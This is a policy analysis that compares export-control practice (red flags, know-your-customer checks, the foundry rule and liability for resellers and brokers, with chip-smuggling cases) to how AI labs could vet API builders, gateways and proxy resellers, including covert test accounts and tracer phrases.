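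BIS shrank the programme in September 2025 by revoking its authorisations in China, which had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there receive manufacturing equipment without individual licences.

The status of the data-centre version is uncertain. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, revised it in January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule. BIS's summary of the removal doesn't mention validated data centres, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the 2024 version applies again.

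A lab could vet a gateway or a large builder in the same way. It would examine the company's misuse policy and evidence of enforcement once, then let the company launch new products without asking each time. This would take much less work than reviewing every product. But a product built on a model can change much faster than a factory full of heavy machinery. The homework app's founders could turn it into a companion app in an afternoon by rewriting the system prompt, so a lab would have to make its approval temporary or keep testing the products.

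### The same steps at a lab

| Export step | Closest counterpart at a lab | What it can prove about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Ratings of how dangerous a model's abilities are | Nothing, but it helps decide how much checking is needed |
| List screening | Unsupported countries and previously banned accounts | Identity, if the customer uses its real name |
| Ownership check | Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies | Ownership, if the records are honest |
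| End-user statement | Questions at sign-up about the product | What the customer claims as its purpose |
| Licence review | Special access for cyber and life-science work; OpenAI's approval of intermediaries | A plausible purpose at the time of approval |
| Pre-licence check | OpenAI's organisation verification; Anthropic's identity checks | Identity |
| Post-shipment verification | No regular counterpart for ordinary apps | Conduct |

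Sign-up questions would take the least effort of any item in the table, but many builders aren't asked any. When PIRG's researchers posed as toy developers, only Anthropic asked what they wanted to build. An answer would be useful even if the lab did nothing with it at first. If the homework app's founders said they were building a tutor for schoolchildren and their traffic later looked like adult role-play, the lab could ask them about their original answer.

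Screening customers against a list is harder for labs than for exporters, who can all consult the same public Entity List. There is no public list of builders that labs have suspended, so a gateway may sign up a company that OpenAI banned the week before. But with a shared list, a builder that one lab suspended by mistake could lose access to every lab's models and might not know whom to ask for a correction.

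Long lists also produce many matches that lead to no further action. The State Department's watch list for weapons exports contains about 295,000 entries. In fiscal year 2025, staff reviewed 173,514 name matches, while the department began only a few hundred checks.

### What an identity check proves

OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity before they can use its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected that a developer would have to show a government-issued photo ID from a permitted country and prove a connection to the organisation. It also expected OpenAI to tie each developer to a single organisation, which would make it harder for one person to open accounts for several fictional companies.

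Anthropic checks some users individually by having them submit an identity document through Persona, an outside verification company. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Anthropic requires this "for a few use cases" without specifying which. Users can try again if a photo is blurry, and can appeal if Anthropic disables their account.

These checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. They also make large networks of fake accounts more expensive, because a network of more than 20,000 accounts, like the one in the last section, would need a lot of documents.

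But a passport doesn't show what an app does. The founders of the homework app could verify their identities in minutes even if they had copied their terms and nobody read their mailbox. The check also covers only the account holder, which may be the gateway instead of the app.

A pre-licence check can reveal more than an identity document because an officer visits the address. The officer might find an empty office, or a five-person firm that has ordered servers for a large data centre. A lab could do a simpler check remotely by downloading the homework app, reading its reviews and asking the founders to demonstrate their complaints system on a video call.

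### Who owns the customer?

Since September 2025, Anthropic has banned companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the subsidiary operates, so a Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner can't use Claude, even if every employee and customer is in Singapore.

In one respect, Anthropic's ban is broader than the government's Affiliates Rule, which isn't in force and covers only companies owned by parties on particular lists. Anthropic's ban applies based on the owner's country, whether or not the owner has done anything wrong. This makes the ban easier to apply, but it also excludes harmless businesses, such as a homework app with a Chinese parent company, however good their misuse policies are.

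Ownership is difficult to verify from outside. Many countries don't publish who ultimately owns a private company, and the shell company that MiniMax used to resell Claude didn't disclose the connection. Exporters face the same problem on a much larger scale. In a case that BIS helped investigate, US prosecutors allege that three people used front companies in Southeast Asia to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China. One of the accused co-founded Super Micro, so asking buyers for more information would probably have done little to prevent the alleged scheme.

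### Special access and purpose

Labs ask the most about purpose when a customer wants something dangerous, such as OpenAI's hacking models or Anthropic's looser safeguards for cybersecurity and life-science work. These special access programmes resemble export licences because the customer has to give a reason before getting access.

An applicant's stated reason needs evidence from someone else. A security company could show a contract in which a client permits it to attack the client's network. A university laboratory could show that its biosafety committee approved the experiment. Such documents are harder to invent than a paragraph about "defensive research", and the AI lab can phone the client or the committee to check them.

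Even then, the AI lab has learned only that the customer has some legitimate use for the model. An employee of a real vaccine laboratory could ask about a virus unrelated to their work. Anyone who stole the laboratory's API key would also get its looser safeguards, so approval can make a stolen key more dangerous. The AI lab should still monitor approved customers' traffic, although this is harder because their ordinary work resembles the misuse that classifiers are meant to detect.

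A special access programme would be excessive for the homework app because the model's ability to explain algebra isn't dangerous. The lab needs to know how the company responds when one of its students starts threatening another, and it can't establish that from the company's answer at sign-up.

### Inspecting an app after launch

The largest gap is the post-shipment check. Labs monitor traffic, and Anthropic promises to audit products that serve minors, but labs have no published routine for checking an ordinary app from the user's side. The natural way to do this would be to use test accounts on the live app.

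The lab's testers would sign up for the homework app the way students do, without telling the company which accounts were theirs. They would ask it to write a threat to a classmate, once at the start of a conversation and once after an hour of friendly chat, because some of the toys' safeguards failed only in longer conversations. One test student would then report another for harassment. If nobody had replied or suspended the account after a week, the lab would know the reporting button didn't work.

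The testers could also put a harmless but unusual phrase in each message, such as "the purple heron of Lisbon". The lab could then find the messages on its servers and see which account they came through and whether they carried a safety identifier. If two test students shared one identifier, or one student got a new identifier with every message, either the builder's system would be faulty or the builder would be dishonest.

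OpenAI could have tried this with the Alilo bunny, which it couldn't trace through the company's domain. An employee could have bought a bunny, said the phrase to it and searched OpenAI's traffic for those words. The same method would work on a proxy service that advertises openly, because a lab can buy access, send a request and see which of its accounts the request arrives on. Each test exposes only one account, but the lab can repeat it, and the accounts it finds may share a payment method with others.

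Failing to find the phrase doesn't prove that the app uses another lab's model. The toy may mishear the phrase, or the builder's software may rewrite the message before passing it on. If the customer has zero data retention, the lab's software has to look for the phrase as requests come in. For a model on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon might have to do the search.

How many tests are enough? If 60 independent attempts to get a threatening message all fail, the lab can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 5% of the time, because

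0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

An app that allowed 5% of attempts would have less than a 5% chance of blocking all 60. But this holds only for the kinds of request the testers tried, and a student with a cleverer approach may succeed more often.

Testing apps would cost much less than sending officers to 73 countries. If each app took two hours of staff time, a lab could test 1,000 apps a year with about one full-time employee, and software could do much of the work. The lab could also choose some apps at random. BIS concentrates on risky shipments, which makes sense when each visit is expensive but doesn't show how common violations are overall. A few hundred random tests would give a lab the first decent estimate of how many of its builders don't enforce their policies.

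A builder might try to recognise testers and treat them differently. The apps that posed as workout coaches and then offered to undress people in photos showed visitors different content depending partly on how they arrived, so testers would have to click on the same advertisements as real customers and use ordinary phones in several countries.

Fake student accounts might also break the app's terms, so the lab should get permission in its contract with the builder. If a gateway sits between the lab and the builder, the gateway's contract would have to include that permission too. The testers should control both accounts in any staged harassment, so that no real child receives a threat. Testing this way is better for privacy than reading logs, because the lab sees only conversations that its own employees wrote.

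### Customer checks at cloud companies

In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed similar customer checks for cloud companies. The US government would require companies that rent out computing power to check their largest AI customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The checks would apply only above a threshold, to avoid burdening everyone else. One argument for the scheme was that a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time, as a lab can.

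The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have needed a written programme for verifying foreign customers. They would also have had to report any they knew were training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

The i2Coalition, a hosting industry group, objected in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), arguing that a cloud company should be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI models. The group had a point, because a company that rents out machines often can't see what runs on them, but a customer willing to hide a dangerous project would also sign a false certificate.

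The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy from March 2025. Since then, the government has added customer checks to its chip rules.

This took a change of approach, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule narrows this position without fully reversing it. The rule regulates the data centre's chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries.

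The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several connected sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

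The chip exporter therefore has to ask about the data centre's customers, and the data centre has to ask who owns those customers. A lab would similarly want a gateway to know its own customers and be able to answer questions about them. But the rule mostly concerns ownership and quantity. A customer with an acceptable parent company could still rent the chips for fraud, and a builder can misuse a finished model with very little computing power.

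### Small builders and borrowed identities

If a lab applied the same licensing system to every builder, it would stop a lot of harmless work. Large companies can wait 62 days and pay a lawyer to fill in forms, but two students with an idea for a homework app probably can't. Some honest developers also don't have an identity document from a permitted country. Forrester expects some people to respond to identity checks by switching to suppliers that don't require them or by running a model on their own machines, either of which would leave the lab unable to monitor them.

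Most of this burden is avoidable, because a test account doesn't delay anyone's launch. A lab could ask every builder two or three questions at sign-up and require documents and interviews only from builders that sell access to others, make products for children or want dangerous capabilities. The homework app deserves little attention when it has 50 users and much more when it has a million, but a lab that checks only at sign-up won't see that growth.

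Identity checks are weakest against people willing to use someone else's identity. The proxy services' suppliers already sell accounts and the phone numbers needed to open them, and they could pay strangers to show a passport. Suppose this costs $50 per account. If a reseller can sell $1,000 of access before the lab closes the account, that is only 5% of its revenue. If the lab closes the account after $40 of sales, the reseller loses money. So the value of an initial identity check depends mostly on how quickly the lab detects misuse afterwards.

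## How do export controls detect diversion, and which methods carry over?

Officials can visit only a small share of buyers, so export controls rely on sellers to notice suspicious orders. A red flag is a fact about a transaction that the seller must look into before going ahead. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the US export regulations lists 29 red flags. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offers cash for a very expensive machine that companies normally buy on credit, or the final destination given for the goods is a freight forwarder, which only passes goods on.

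### The duty to ask

If nothing looks suspicious, a seller can generally take the customer's word about who will use the goods. Once a red flag appears in the information it receives, the seller has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and weigh the answers against everything else it knows. If the customer has a good explanation, the sale can probably go ahead. If not, the seller should drop the sale or send the facts to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks BIS treating it as having known about a violation.

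A seller can't escape this duty by avoiding the facts, a practice BIS calls self-blinding. If managers tell salespeople to stop customers from mentioning where the goods will go, the company is still liable, and BIS usually counts the policy against it. Without this rule, companies could reduce their liability by asking fewer questions. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company, so staff need to know whom to tell about a red flag.

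A lab that followed these rules wouldn't have to search the web for misuse, because the duty covers only information that comes to the seller. Google wouldn't have had to look for the toys advertised as using Gemini, but once PIRG reported them, it would have had to question the makers. If the founders of the homework app told a lab's salesperson that they also resold plain model access, the lab couldn't later claim that it didn't know.

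Zero data retention is a harder case because it looks a lot like self-blinding but some customers have good reasons to ask for it. The lab can still question a customer whose request counts or classifier results look odd.

### Red flags for AI chips

In May 2025, BIS added 11 red flags for advanced chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Some suggest that the buyer isn't a real business, such as an address that is a virtual office or a website that differs suspiciously between English and another language. Others include a data centre that can't confirm it has enough electricity, cooling and space to run the chips, and a cloud company that can't confirm its users aren't headquartered in China.

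BIS also suggests asking new customers for a business licence and a signed statement naming the end user. It recommends visiting the data centre or sending an independent auditor. A customer's refusal to sign may be a red flag.

Some of these flags would catch many honest companies. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. BIS also tells sellers to check whether a new customer was incorporated after that date. Every AI start-up founded since ChatGPT came out fits both descriptions. This is tolerable when the seller only has to ask questions, which an honest start-up can answer, but these flags would be a bad reason to refuse a customer.

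### Comparing orders with demand

A seller can also compare an order with what the buyer could plausibly use. One BIS flag is an order for enough parts to service a hundred pieces of military or space equipment when the seller knows the destination country has only two.

Officials can do something similar with a whole country's trade data. If a country imports far more AI chips than its data centres could run, some of them are probably going elsewhere. BIS says it continuously monitors licensing and trade data, but demand is hard to estimate in a fast-growing industry. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), FDD, a Washington research institute, reports that orders from Southeast Asia surged over the previous year, during a boom in data-centre construction. The surge could come from smuggling, real local demand or both. Chinese companies' overseas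 subsidiaries may have bought some of the chips openly, since the Commerce Department didn't clarify until 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

A lab has the same difficulty with a new app. It can see that requests have increased tenfold in a month, but it can't tell from the total whether the app has become popular or its owner has started reselling access.

### Clauses that ban re-export

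Article 12g of EU Regulation 833/2014, the main EU law on trade sanctions against Russia, applies to exporters that sell certain sensitive goods to buyers in most countries outside the EU. Their contracts must forbid the buyer to re-export the goods to Russia and must include adequate remedies for a breach, such as a financial penalty or the right to cancel. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell the national authorities.

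In the United States, BIS's 2025 chip guidance only recommends a similar promise from customers to follow the export rules and pass the same requirements on to their own customers.

These clauses don't detect much, because a smuggler will sign either kind of promise. But they make it easier to act after someone else has detected diversion, because the seller only has to show that the buyer passed the goods on. OpenAI's rule that businesses need approval before giving third parties direct access to its models works the same way, so OpenAI can close a concealed reseller's account without proving that any of the reseller's customers did harm. Labs could also copy the European reporting duty by requiring gateways to tell them when they catch a reseller.

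### The chips that TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. Because its factories use American technology, it can't make chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a US licence. But a TSMC-made chip turned up inside Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910B.

TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, found a TSMC chip in a Huawei processor by taking the processor apart, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. The chip reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on its restricted trade list, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists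 company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025).

By then, TSMC had made many of the chips. *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reports an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, that TSMC produced nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the number was more than 2 million, according to *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

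In October 2025, TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC in a newer Huawei processor too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei may have been using up old stock, so this doesn't prove the diversion continued. But the US government couldn't recover the chips by blacklisting the company that ordered them.

Under an existing red flag, chipmakers were supposed to be suspicious of certain designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS later concluded that this wasn't enough. A chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit, and a customer could order one just under the threshold and have another company build it into something more powerful. A customer's contract might also forbid the chipmaker to examine the design file.

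### Making the buyer prove its case

BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry rule. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The rule treats any advanced logic chip (roughly, one made with a 16-nanometre process or finer) as a controlled AI chip, so the foundry needs a licence to ship it unless someone can show that it isn't one.

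ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) explains the three ways to overcome the presumption in the original rule:

- A vetted designer states that the chip's performance is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Packaging means putting the bare silicon into a finished component.
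- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS's initial list of approved designers had 33 names, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. Less famous designers from Taiwan and certain friendly countries could qualify temporarily if they agreed to share information about themselves. The foundry had to fill in a vetting form for each of these designers and send BIS a sales report every quarter. One question on the form is whether anyone in the deal seems to be overpaying. BIS gave foundries this work because only a few of them can make such chips, while there are many designers.

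As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't have qualified as a vetted designer. TSMC would have had to either package the chips itself and vouch for their size, use an approved packager, or apply for a licence. This requirement is much stronger than a red flag, because it would have applied even if TSMC suspected nothing. It also relies on facts that the chipmaker can check. TSMC knows which process it used to make a chip, even if it's wrong about who will end up with it.

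The options may still have been too generous, since BIS narrowed them in November 2026 for designers it hasn't vetted, according to Morrison Foerster.

Labs could similarly presume that an account that looks like a reseller is one, unless the builder has passed a review, an approved gateway has vouched for it, or the lab has run its own tests and found a working product. The burden would fall mainly on small builders. Apple can easily get onto an approved list, but the founders of the homework app might lose their users before anyone reads their application.

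### A warehouse of fake servers

The largest recent smuggling case involves $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be the end user. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly took this route in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

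In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's premises and recorded 2,107 servers there, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. EconoTimes also reports that Sun answered questions while allegedly posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

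Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is still at large, and Super Micro is not a defendant. In December, prosecutors charged a fourth man, Sam Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers, according to *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

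When prosecutors announced the first charges, they credited an FBI investigation, with help from BIS and others, but didn't explain what had made investigators suspicious. If the allegations are true, the August audit produced evidence that helped the smugglers, because the auditors counted fake servers that the buyer had prepared for them. Plugging in a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed the fakes.

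They could also have asked about electricity. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, 2,107 servers need about 21 megawatts, and a buyer would struggle to fake a power connection that large. Similarly, a lab can rely more on secret test accounts than on a demonstration on a video call, because the builder can't easily prepare for the accounts.

### Signals that a lab could use

Most of the export flags have a fairly close counterpart in data that labs already have or can find online. The table compares the flags with the resellers that Anthropic and others have described.

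| Signal at the lab | Similar export flag | Resellers it could catch | Honest builders it could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage far above the app's public size | Parts for a hundred machines in a country with two | A reseller that puts many customers on one account | An app that goes viral, or one that schools buy directly |
| Traffic unlike the stated purpose | A bakery that orders lasers | The account that more than a dozen unrelated customers shared | A start-up that changes its product |
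| New accounts that share payment details with each other or with a banned account | A new customer with the same managers as a blacklisted company | DeepSeek's accounts | An agency that builds apps for many clients |
| Near-identical prompts or timing across many accounts | No close match | Distillation networks | Builders that copied the same free template |
| Missing safety identifiers, or a new one for every request | An order whose final user is unknown | Careless resellers | Small builders that haven't heard of identifiers |
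| Access on sale for less than the lab charges | A buyer that overpays | Proxy services that advertise large discounts | A start-up that spends investors' money on cheap trials |
| No product that anyone can find | A company with little presence online | Shell companies without a real product | A company that hasn't launched yet |

To use the first signal, a lab needs a rough idea of normal use. If each of the homework app's million students sends 100 requests a month, the lab receives 100 million. With only 5,000 users, the same traffic would mean more than 650 requests per person per day, far too many for algebra homework.

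But this comparison would have missed most of the large proxy networks. Moonshot secretly relayed an average of about six requests per account per day to Claude, fewer than a keen student might send.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the same problem with rented computing power. If a customer can split a job across ten groups of machines, the limit on each group has to be ten times lower to catch it. A limit low enough to catch a network of thousands of accounts would catch nearly everyone.

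The lab therefore has to link the accounts. Tang and Tran suggest looking at payment details, identity and the timing of use, which are among the clues Anthropic used against the distillers. They warn that this means more logging and identity checks for researchers and start-ups that have done nothing wrong.

Volume and payment details might not have exposed the studio behind the fake dating profiles. A lab would have had a better chance of catching it by signing up as a customer and asking the character whether it was a real person.

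### What happens to a fast-growing start-up?

Suppose the homework app grows from 20,000 users to a million in September because several school districts adopt it. Students log in through their schools' websites, so the app store shows hardly any new downloads. The founders open a second account on the same credit card to handle the load, and they have never set up safety identifiers. The app now has three of the signals in the table, although the founders' only lapse was not using an optional feature.

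The lab could resolve this quickly by asking the founders for evidence, such as a contract with a school district, and phoning the district to confirm it. The lab can usually keep serving the app while it waits, whereas an exporter has to hold the goods.

Combining signals also protects honest builders, but it lets more resellers through. Imagine that a lab has 100,000 business accounts, of which 500 belong to concealed resellers. These numbers are invented. Sudden growth flags half the resellers and 2% of the honest accounts, and sharing payment details with a banned account flags 40% of the resellers and 0.2% of the honest accounts. If the two signals are independent:

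| Rule | Resellers flagged | Honest builders flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden growth | 250 | 1,990 | 11% |
| Shared payment details | 200 | 199 | 50% |
| Both | 100 | 4 | 96% |

A lab that suspended every fast-growing account would hurt about eight honest builders for each reseller. Requiring both signals nearly eliminates that harm but misses 400 of the 500 resellers. The best policy is probably to ask questions after one signal and restrict access after several, or when the builder won't answer. The signals overlap more than this calculation assumes. An agency that puts ten clients' apps on one card may also grow quickly, so the lab should review each case before suspending anyone.

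### How well do the export methods work?

Export controls haven't stopped the smuggling. EconoTimes describes five US prosecutions with 14 defendants, involving servers allegedly bound for China through Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. In one case, the buyer of the chips was supposedly an estate agency, Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. Like the bakery buying lasers, an estate agency has no obvious use for the goods. In another case, a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner over more than $300 million of servers.

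These cases don't reveal what share of smuggled chips the authorities catch, because nobody can count the shipments that went undetected. Each prosecution is still partly a success, since someone found the diversion. The controls also make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers wouldn't need thousands of fake servers if they could ship openly.

But the sellers' own checks did badly in the two biggest cases. Outsiders exposed the Sophgo chips by taking apart a finished product, and Super Micro's inspectors allegedly counted dummy servers. Red flags are most useful when the seller wants to notice them, and prosecutors say two of the people behind the Super Micro scheme were senior staff at the company, one of whom ran business development. Labs face a milder version of this problem when a suspicious-looking account is also one of their best customers.

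Chip companies are now trying to get better evidence of where their chips are after a sale. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its newest chips are operating in. Prototypes of such technology locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, and the experts Tang and Tran consulted saw it mainly as a way to decide where to investigate. An AI lab already receives a signal every time someone uses its model, so it has less excuse than a chip company for learning about misuse from journalists.

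## How does export law divide liability among sellers, brokers and resellers?

Several companies have usually handled a shipment by the time it reaches a banned user, and each can blame another. US export law holds each company responsible for its own actions, and what the company knew largely determines how serious its violation is. BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the US export regulations, lists the violations.

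| What the company did | What it must have known |
|---|---|
| Exported without a required licence | Usually nothing |
| Caused, helped or approved someone else's violation | The rule doesn't mention knowledge |
| Bought, sold, stored, financed, moved or serviced goods involved in a violation | That a violation had happened or was coming |
| Misled BIS, directly or through someone else | The rule doesn't mention knowledge |
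| Committed or aided a violation wilfully, which is a crime | That the conduct was unlawful |

### Liability without fault

Coastal PVA Technology, a California company, makes brushes for cleaning silicon wafers. Between 2021 and 2024, it sold about $400,000 of them through two Chinese distributors to subsidiaries of the chipmaker SMIC. The brushes aren't on the US list of controlled goods, but the buyers were on the Entity List, so Coastal needed a licence. A senior executive told BIS that the company hadn't known this. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026) still charged Coastal with 18 violations.

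Lawyers call this strict liability. BIS had to show that the exports needed a licence and didn't have one, but not that Coastal meant to break the law. Because ignorance is no defence, companies have a reason to learn what they may export. The rule can also punish an honest mistake, so the outcome depends heavily on BIS's discretion. In its penalty guidelines, BIS says it often closes isolated, good-faith mistakes with no action or a warning letter. But Coastal's sales went on for three years, and it had no formal export compliance policy.

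Some licence requirements depend on the exporter's knowledge, including the one in the November 2026 rule on chips for data centres. An exporter that is honestly mistaken about the data centre's customers hasn't broken that rule.

### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the export regulations defines knowledge to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". The same definition applies where a rule uses a phrase such as "reason to know".

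A reseller that is almost sure its customer will send the goods to a banned factory therefore counts as knowing it, even if the customer never says so. A reseller that could have found out by looking into it further doesn't clearly meet the definition. In 2004, BIS proposed a broader test based on what a reasonable person would have known and sought to replace the words "high probability", but the current definition still contains them. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, US anti-bribery law has used the same "high probability" test since 1988 for companies that pay bribes through agents. Those companies also have a reason not to ask what an intermediary is doing for them.

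This kind of knowledge concerns facts, such as who will receive the goods. Coastal knew its brushes were going to SMIC's subsidiaries but apparently didn't know it needed a licence. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove wilfulness, which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software and hardware, knew that its customer, the Central South CAD Center, was an alias for a Chinese military university. It also knew that sales to the university needed licences, because its export control officer had emailed colleagues to say so in February 2015, on the day the US government put the university on the Entity List. The sales continued for more than five years. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject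 was "too sensitive".

The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that staff in China hid the real customer from Cadence's own compliance department. The American parent still accepted responsibility for its subsidiary's employees, some of whom had earned commission on the sales.

### Helping with someone else's violation

A company can break US export law without exporting anything. Exyte, which builds chip factories, had suppliers in China deliver about $2.8 million of equipment, such as flowmeters, to an SMIC site in Beijing. US export rules still covered the goods even though they were already in China. Some of the deliveries went through local distributors, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Exyte paid $1.5 million after BIS found that it had caused the transfers and knew who the end user was, although it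 didn't realise that a delivery within China could need a US licence.

Solventum, a Minnesota medical products company, paid $1.6 million in April 2026 for aiding or abetting two violations. In one, it helped supply 87 filtration devices to another SMIC subsidiary. The purchase order and Solventum's internal order form both contained "SMSC", an alias on the Entity List (Global Sanctions, *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports*, 2026), so a search of the form for listed aliases would have found it.

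A separate rule, General Prohibition Ten, covers people who deal with the goods before or after the violation. A bank can't knowingly finance a smuggled server, and a technician can't knowingly repair one. The rule applies only to those who know about the violation, so a shipping company that carries a sealed box without knowing of any violation hasn't broken it. If the company learns on the way that the papers are false, it can't simply finish the delivery. Even an exporter that reports its own violation needs BIS's permission to service the goods, because it now knows about the violation.

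### When the buyer arranges the shipment

The American seller is normally the exporter, and has to work out whether a sale needs a licence and, if so, get one. But sometimes the foreign buyer hires its own agent in the United States, often a freight forwarder, to collect and ship the goods. Officials call this a routed export.

Under BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, a seller can transfer its licensing duties only if the foreign buyer expressly accepts them in writing, so hiring an agent is not enough by itself. The buyer's US agent then becomes the exporter. The agent also needs written authority from the buyer, so that it can't later claim it only shipped the goods. BIS, then called BXA, introduced this system in 2000 to make a party clearly responsible for the licence in every transaction.

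The seller keeps some duties after the handover. It has to supply the goods' export classification if the buyer asks, and pass on anything it knows that would affect whether the sale needs a licence. For example, if the buyer once mentioned a military customer, the seller has to tell the agent.

### Brokers who never own the goods

Suppose a dealer in Florida introduces a machine-gun factory in Eastern Europe to a defence ministry in Africa and takes a 5% commission. The guns never enter the United States, so there is no American export to license. The dealer never owns or ships them.

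Part 129 of the State Department's arms regulations covers brokers, who act for others to facilitate the sale or transfer of weapons. Brokers must generally register with the State Department and report their activities every year, and for many weapons they need approval before they start arranging the deal. The rules apply to Americans anywhere, to foreigners in the United States, and to foreign companies that Americans own or control. Companies that only finance, insure or transport the weapons don't have to register.

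Brokers need separate rules because they can do much of the harm without shipping anything a customs officer could inspect. A dealer in Florida can connect a banned buyer with a factory willing to supply guns by phone. If the government waited for a violation, it might not learn of the dealer until the guns had arrived. Requiring brokers to register and seek approval lets the government know who they are and gives it a chance to stop the deal.

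The European Union takes a narrower approach in Regulation 2021/821, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The regulation defines brokering as arranging deals between two countries outside the EU, or buying goods in one such country to send to another. It doesn't require brokers to register. A broker of listed goods needs authorisation if a national authority warns it that the goods may be intended for certain dangerous uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. A broker that knows about such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend these rules to unlisted goods, and they regulate arms brokers separately.

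The EU's rules for dual-use goods require no paperwork from most honest brokers. But an authority can't warn a broker it doesn't know about, and a dishonest broker won't volunteer what it knows. The American system is more burdensome, but it makes sense for machine guns. In the market for AI access, the closest equivalent to a broker would be someone on Telegram who introduces customers to proxy services for a fee. A gateway buys and resells access itself, so it is closer to a distributor.

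### What companies have paid

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). For a wilful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting or receiving American goods.

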